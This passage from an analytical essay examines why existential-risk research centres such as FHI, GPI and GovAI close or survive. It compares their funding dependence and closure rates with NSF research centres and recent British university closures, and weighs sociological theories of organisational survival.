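A university can no longer stop GovAI from hiring, but a donor still could by withdrawing funding. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given it nearly $3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $600,000 and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* entry. Open Philanthropy provided almost 80% of this money, close to its share of FHI's later major grants.

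GovAI acknowledged in 2024 that it relied on a few funders, and planned to hire a full-time fundraiser. It also expected a new grant from Open Philanthropy to cover most of its costs for two years. BERI also relies on a few donors. Jaan Tallinn had given it more than $7 million by July 2022 and Open Philanthropy more than $3.3 million, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* entry. Open Philanthropy later gave $70,000 for BERI's 2024 group of university collaborators. If these donors lost interest in existential risk, the university centres, the charity that helps them and the groups that had left could all run short of money at the same time.

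GovAI's success is also only weak evidence that FHI as a whole would have done well outside Oxford. The team that left was FHI's largest, DeepMind wanted to hire its leader, most of its network was already outside Oxford, and governments were about to take its subject very seriously. Bostrom also started a new organisation, but he had already written a bestseller.

Leaving the university would have been much riskier for a group of young philosophers. Few governments seek advice on population ethics, so their next jobs would mostly be in philosophy departments, where a few years at an unfamiliar non-profit might count against them.

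## How research centres in other fields fare, and theories of why

Two of the four main centres at Oxford and Cambridge have closed. Research centres in other subjects close too, and American researchers have followed some groups of them for decades. Their figures give a rough idea of how many closures to expect in a group of four.

### A closure rate for four centres

FHI closed after about eighteen years and GPI after about seven and a half. By December 2026 CSER had been open for fourteen years and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence for ten. That is two closures in a combined total of about 50 years, a rate of 4% per centre per year. At that rate, a new centre would have about a two-in-three chance of lasting ten years and a 44% chance of lasting twenty.

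This figure is very uncertain because it rests on only two closures. If closures happen at random and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The 95% confidence interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, and dividing by 50 gives a rate of about 0.5% to 14% a year. At the lowest rate 95% of centres would last ten years, and at the highest fewer than a quarter would.

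Even this wide interval understates the uncertainty, because the sample is selected. People only started asking why these centres close after two of the four had closed. The same calculation at the beginning of April 2024 would have given about 43 centre-years and no closures.

The closures of FHI and GPI are also not independent, because the two centres had the same host faculty, the same main donor and, for a time, the same building. If a single change at Oxford or in the donor's plans contributed to both closures, they are closer to one event than two.

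The rate also depends on which centres belong in the sample and what counts as a closure.

| What the count includes | Closures | Centre-years | Rate per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four centres | 2 | 50 | 4.0% | 0.5–14% |
| The same, with the Oxford closures as one event | 1 | 50 | 2.0% | 0.05–11% |
| The four, plus GovAI's departure as a closure | 3 | 54 | 5.6% | 1.1–16% |
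| The four, plus the Uehiro centre as still open | 2 | 73 | 2.7% | 0.3–10% |

GovAI did well after leaving its university, so "closure" is a harsh word for what happened to it, and the Uehiro centre mostly studied questions in practical ethics other than existential risk. But the uncertainty intervals overlap so much that counting the two as closures of existential risk centres or leaving them out makes little difference.

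### American centres after their grants end

The best-studied group is the Industry–University Cooperative Research Centers, a programme of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) that has launched more than 140 centres since about 1980. Member companies usually pay a centre $30,000 to $50,000 a year, vote on what it should research, and share the results. The NSF adds a five-year grant, renewable once, and then expects the centre to manage without it.

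*Research Center Sustainability and Survival* (Gray, Tornatzky and colleagues, 2012) describes a study in which Lindsey McGowen contacted all 70 centres that no longer had NSF money. More than 75% were still operating a year after the money stopped, and about 65% were still operating when she studied them in 2010. Some had by then gone without NSF money for more than twenty years. Most of the losses therefore came by the end of the first year without it. If the later closures were spread over about ten years on average, only 1% or 2% of the remaining centres closed each year.

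About 12% of centres leave the NSF programme during their first award and another 26% before the end of the second, so many do not reach ten years of support. A few leave by choice, but Gray and colleagues estimate that nearly a third of all centres launched closed early because they failed to satisfy the companies, the university or others they relied on. Losing a third over ten years is equivalent to losing about 4% a year.

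The NSF's Engineering Research Centers are larger. The NSF supports a successful one for ten or eleven years, usually providing between a third and a half of its income. *Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers* (Williams and Lewis, 2010) found that 27 (82%) of the 33 centres whose support had ended were still running. Of the other six, one had merged into a new centre at the same university. The report does not give closing dates, but the 33 centres had spent a combined 180 to 250 years without NSF money, so the closure rate was between 2.4% and 3.4% a year.

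| Group | Sample | Period | Result | Closures per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry–university centres, from launch | All centres launched | First ten years | Nearly a third closed | About 4% |
| Industry–university centres, after NSF funding | 70 | Up to about 25 years | About 65% still open | Up to 25% in the first year, then perhaps 1–2% |
| Engineering centres, after NSF funding | 33 | Up to about 15 years | 82% still open | 2.4–3.4% |
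| Existential risk centres | 4 | 2005–2026 | Two closed | 4% (0.5–14%) |

If existential risk centres closed at about the same rate as the engineering centres, 3% a year, fifty centre-years would produce 1.5 closures on average, with a 44% chance of two or more. If they closed at twice that rate, 6% a year, there would be a 42% chance of two or fewer. Two closures are therefore unsurprising at either rate, and the Oxford and Cambridge centres may be typical.

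The American studies also define survival loosely. More than 80% of the surviving engineering centres had less money than before, and two had only one or two academics left. By this standard, FHI would still have counted as surviving in 2023, when it had been unable to hire for about three years. The engineering figures also leave out centres that lost their NSF award early. The NSF had made 54 awards by 2009, of which 15 were still running and 33 had ended normally. Some of the other six were probably early failures.

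A more basic difference is that professors and graduate students do most of the research at the industry–university centres, and the professors hold posts in ordinary departments, whereas most of FHI's staff did not. When money runs short, two professors can keep such a centre going in name while they continue to teach.

The closest American equivalent to FHI or GPI would be an "organised research unit". The University of Texas System's *Organized Research Units* defines this as a unit that supports interdisciplinary research to complement departments' work, and it can be in any subject. Nobody seems to have published a study of how long such units last.

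### Why the American centres failed

*Factors in the Success or Failure of Industry-University Cooperative Research Centers* covers 23 centres and identifies 22 factors that seem to matter, including relations with the host university. With almost as many factors as centres, it is hard to know which were important.

McGowen's statistics are only a little more helpful. Three factors accounted for about half of the variation in survival: whether a centre had completed its first NSF award, its budget in its last year of NSF funding, and how much American companies were spending on research that year. The first two are largely signs that a centre was already healthy, so they do little to explain why it survived.

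Gray and colleagues therefore compared four centres that failed with one that lasted, giving them letters instead of names. Two of the failures came early and had causes that existential risk centres don't share. Center A studied drug manufacturing at universities that had no doctoral programmes in the subject and couldn't do the kind of basic research that rival companies might be willing to share. Center B had excellent biologists, but biotechnology companies feared losing patents if they pooled their research. Its professors also lost interest when they could apply elsewhere for grants worth millions.

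Center P is much more like FHI. It was thriving in its seventh year, with more than 50 member organisations, when its founding director left. A scientist reluctantly took over, and the university gave them no time off from other academic work. Two years later the half-time administrator left. The replacement already had another full-time job on campus and was supposed to give Center P a fifth of their time, so the centre fell behind on billing its members.

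A partner university offered to take over as the lead site, but the dean and the research officers opposed this. Nobody took charge of the application for more NSF money, and Center P dissolved in its eleventh year, when it had 20 voting members and a budget of $1.7 million.

Like FHI, Center P closed while outsiders were still willing to pay for its research. Both had lost an experienced administrator and received only part-time cover, and both failed to move to a friendlier host. One of Center P's partner groups then continued on its own with about half of the member organisations, somewhat as GovAI did after leaving Oxford. The main difference is that Center P's trouble began when its director left, whereas FHI had the same director throughout.

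Center C lasted twenty years. For its first ten, the host university paid for an administrative assistant, an accountant and part of the director's salary. This support ended at about the time that a sympathetic dean left. The director wanted to stay but took another job, and two interim directors followed in two years. Then nine companies left during the economic downturn that began in 2001, several of them complaining about chaotic management. The companies on the centre's board had asked the university to restore some of the money, but their request failed, as did Open Philanthropy's approach to Oxford's vice-chancellor.

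The centre that lasted, Center Z, went through the same downturn. Two professors who had worked together for decades founded it, and when one retired, the other became director. The university hired new academics in the same subject and renovated the laboratories. As its American members merged or disappeared, Center Z looked for new members in Europe and Asia.

Unlike most of the evidence about FHI, the evidence on these cases includes notes from before the failures as well as people's later memories, because the NSF had assigned an evaluator to each centre while it was open. The researchers conclude that leadership mattered most. They may be right, but they chose the five cases knowing how each one ended, and it is easy to find fault with the leaders of something that has failed. Hindsight is less of a problem for the evidence about the host universities' decisions. In both of the later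 failures, the university refused fairly small amounts of help to a centre that still had paying members.

The surviving centres took different forms. A steel research centre in Colorado kept to the NSF's model, while a polymer centre in Massachusetts split its members into smaller groups with their own interests. A communications centre at Villanova University switched to contract research after its founding director died. Ohio State's welding centre became an independent non-profit early on and later did about $25 million of research a year. It kept its links with the university by paying to join three of Ohio State's other centres.

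### British closures in other fields

British universities are now under more financial pressure than they were when FHI opened. In a survey of finance chiefs at 74 English institutions, 85% reported a deficit, no surplus or a smaller surplus than before, and all but two thought the problem was long-term, according to News Anyway's *Research England ends three targeted university funds after £390 million of investment* (2026). A university in this position has good reason to review units that cost more than they bring in.

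University College London (UCL) announced in February 2026 that it would disband its Institute of Advanced Studies at the end of July. The institute, founded in 2015, brought together researchers from across the humanities and social sciences. It had several dozen research fellows and a handful of permanent academics and support staff, and hosted more than 20 smaller centres and networks. UCL called it "not sustainable" in its current form, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL axes ‘utopian’ Institute of Advanced Studies* (2026). *UCL to close progressive Institute of Advanced Studies* (Wright, 2026) reports that some members think a wider loss of respect for their subjects is behind the decision.

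Like FHI and GPI, the institute was interdisciplinary, fairly young and mostly made up of people on fellowships, but it had nothing to do with existential risk or effective altruism. Its closure makes it more plausible that a university could close GPI for reasons unrelated to its ideas, though nobody has confirmed why GPI closed.

UK in a Changing Europe is a research group at King's College London that explains Britain's relations with the European Union to the public. The Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder, had supported it since 2014, but said in September 2024 it would stop in April 2025. In an open letter, 38 MPs and 28 peers asked the council to reconsider, according to Times Higher Education's *MPs urge ESRC to rethink defunding King's Brexit thinktank* (2024).

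The council's head, Stian Westlake, praised the group for enriching public debate but thought open competitions were a fairer way to award money. He said new competitions were coming, but that this was "not a promise of future funding", according to Times Higher Education's *ESRC chief defends ending funding for Brexit thinktank*.

King's College London then supported the group itself, according to the former Europe minister Denis MacShane (*As Burnham Ponders Reconnection to Europe He Needs Expert Advice*). This kept it open for about another twenty months. In October 2026 its director, Anand Menon, announced that it would close at the end of the year (Times Higher Education, *King’s Brexit thinktank to close after losing funding*, 2026). A centre can therefore close because nobody has replaced its main funder, even if it has a friendly host, a subject that politicians care about and dozens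 of supporters in parliament.

Even an established field such as neuroscience evidently offers little protection when core funding ends. The leaders of three internationally known neuroscience programmes are leaving Cambridge after the Medical Research Council withdrew its core support, according to Times Higher Education's *Cambridge ‘mishandling’ job losses after MRC funding changes* (2026). Scientists who are losing their jobs have accused the university of handling the process badly.

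Independent centres can fail in the same way. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre, a Catholic institute in Oxford independent of the university, closed in the same month as GPI. It opened in 1977 and relied on annual collections in Catholic churches. Its trustee, a charity of the Catholic bishops, closed it on financial grounds, according to The Catholic Weekly's *Leading Catholic bioethics think tank in UK closes down*.

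These cases drew public attention because the centres closed, so they cannot show how often centres close. They do suggest that losing a main funder is a common reason for closure. FHI differs from these centres because it still had a willing donor.

### Dependence on whoever controls a resource

Sociologists have developed several theories that might explain why some centres last and others don't. One is resource dependence, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that outsiders have power over an organisation when they control something it needs. That power is greatest when the organisation can't do without the resource or get it elsewhere, and when the outsiders can decide freely who gets it.

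The theory predicts that research centres with a single irreplaceable supplier are most at risk, and that they will try to protect themselves by finding other suppliers or giving the existing one what it wants.

*The dynamics of university units as a multi-level process* applies this to 20 communication science units at Swiss universities. Its model adds that one resource cannot always substitute for another. It also uses the idea of a credibility cycle, in which researchers use their reputation to win resources, then use those resources to do work that adds to their reputation. The cycle depends partly on whose opinion counts. FHI had plenty of credibility with its donors, but less with the philosophers, whose faculty controlled its appointments.

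FHI fits the theory well because outside money could not replace its host's permission to hire. Its failed plans to move to a college or to the physics department were attempts to get that permission elsewhere.

GovAI fits the theory less well, because it relies heavily on one donor but has kept growing. A defender of the theory could reasonably reply that the donor hasn't withdrawn yet. But then the theory is better for identifying who could close a centre than for predicting whether they will.

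When Salancik and Pfeffer studied departments at the University of Illinois in the 1970s, they found that those with the most outside grants tended to have the most power in the university. FHI brought its faculty a record donation but ended up with very little power. Perhaps the faculty never came to depend on FHI's money because grants that pay little towards overheads leave the host to cover the rest.

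### Pressure to resemble a department

In their 1983 article "The Iron Cage Revisited", Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that three pressures make organisations of the same kind grow alike. Organisations have to follow the rules of governments and funders, they copy seemingly successful organisations when unsure what to do, and they employ people whose professional training taught them the same ideas about how things should work.

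The article is about why organisations become similar, not why they survive. In 1977, John Meyer and Brian Rowan had argued that organisations win support by adopting the forms that others expect, even if this doesn't make them more efficient. Together, the two arguments predict that a centre with degrees, professors and papers in the usual journals will outlast one without them.

CSER is a good example, since its degree and endowed chair now make it look rather like a small department. FHI, which has closed, refused to become anything like one.

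But GPI is a serious problem for this theory. It did more than any of the others to meet the ordinary standards of academic philosophy, yet it lasted only seven years. One could answer that GPI had no degree or permanent posts, and that universities may care more about whether a centre is structured like a department than about what it publishes. That is plausible, but it is an after-the-fact explanation meant to save the theory from a single counterexample.

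The American evidence gives the theory little help. McGowen recorded which of the NSF's standard features each centre had kept, such as its arrangements with member companies, and found that this did not help to explain which centres survived. (This is only an indirect test, because a centre can follow the NSF's model closely without looking much like a department.)

### Conditions for a new intellectual movement

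Scott Frickel and Neil Gross were interested in new schools of thought rather than organisations. In "A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements" (2005), they asked why some groups with unorthodox ideas win a place in universities while others disappear. They proposed that a movement is more likely to succeed under four conditions:

- Respected academics are dissatisfied with the way their field is going.

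- The movement can get jobs, money and prestige for its members.

- There are places where members can meet possible recruits regularly, such as graduate programmes and conferences.

- Members present their ideas in a way that appeals to what other academics already care about.

The theory predicts that existential risk research will become established where all four conditions are present, and CSER comes close to having them all. Rees and Price had as much standing as any academics in Britain, and they evidently thought universities were neglecting an important subject. CSER has since found a range of donors and takes in students every year, and its degree has a title that people in many departments could accept.

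FHI met at least the middle two conditions for several years, since it had money and jobs to offer and its Research Scholars Programme brought in young people. It was weak on the fourth, at least among the philosophers who hosted it. Even so, if the theory applied to centres, a movement with that much money and talent should have been able to keep its best-known centre open.

A movement can do well while one of its organisations fails. The yearly output that Jehn and colleagues counted had grown many times over by 2023, when FHI had been shrinking for three years. Many of FHI's former staff kept working on its subjects at other organisations. Frickel and Gross therefore explain the field's growth better than they explain FHI's closure.

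Cambridge may soon provide a better test of the first two theories. CSER will probably need new money for some of its staff in 2029, and the Leverhulme centre's original grant is ending. If resource dependence is the better explanation, both centres will lose staff unless they find new donors. If resembling a department protects a centre, the university will use its own money to pay at least the people who teach the courses.
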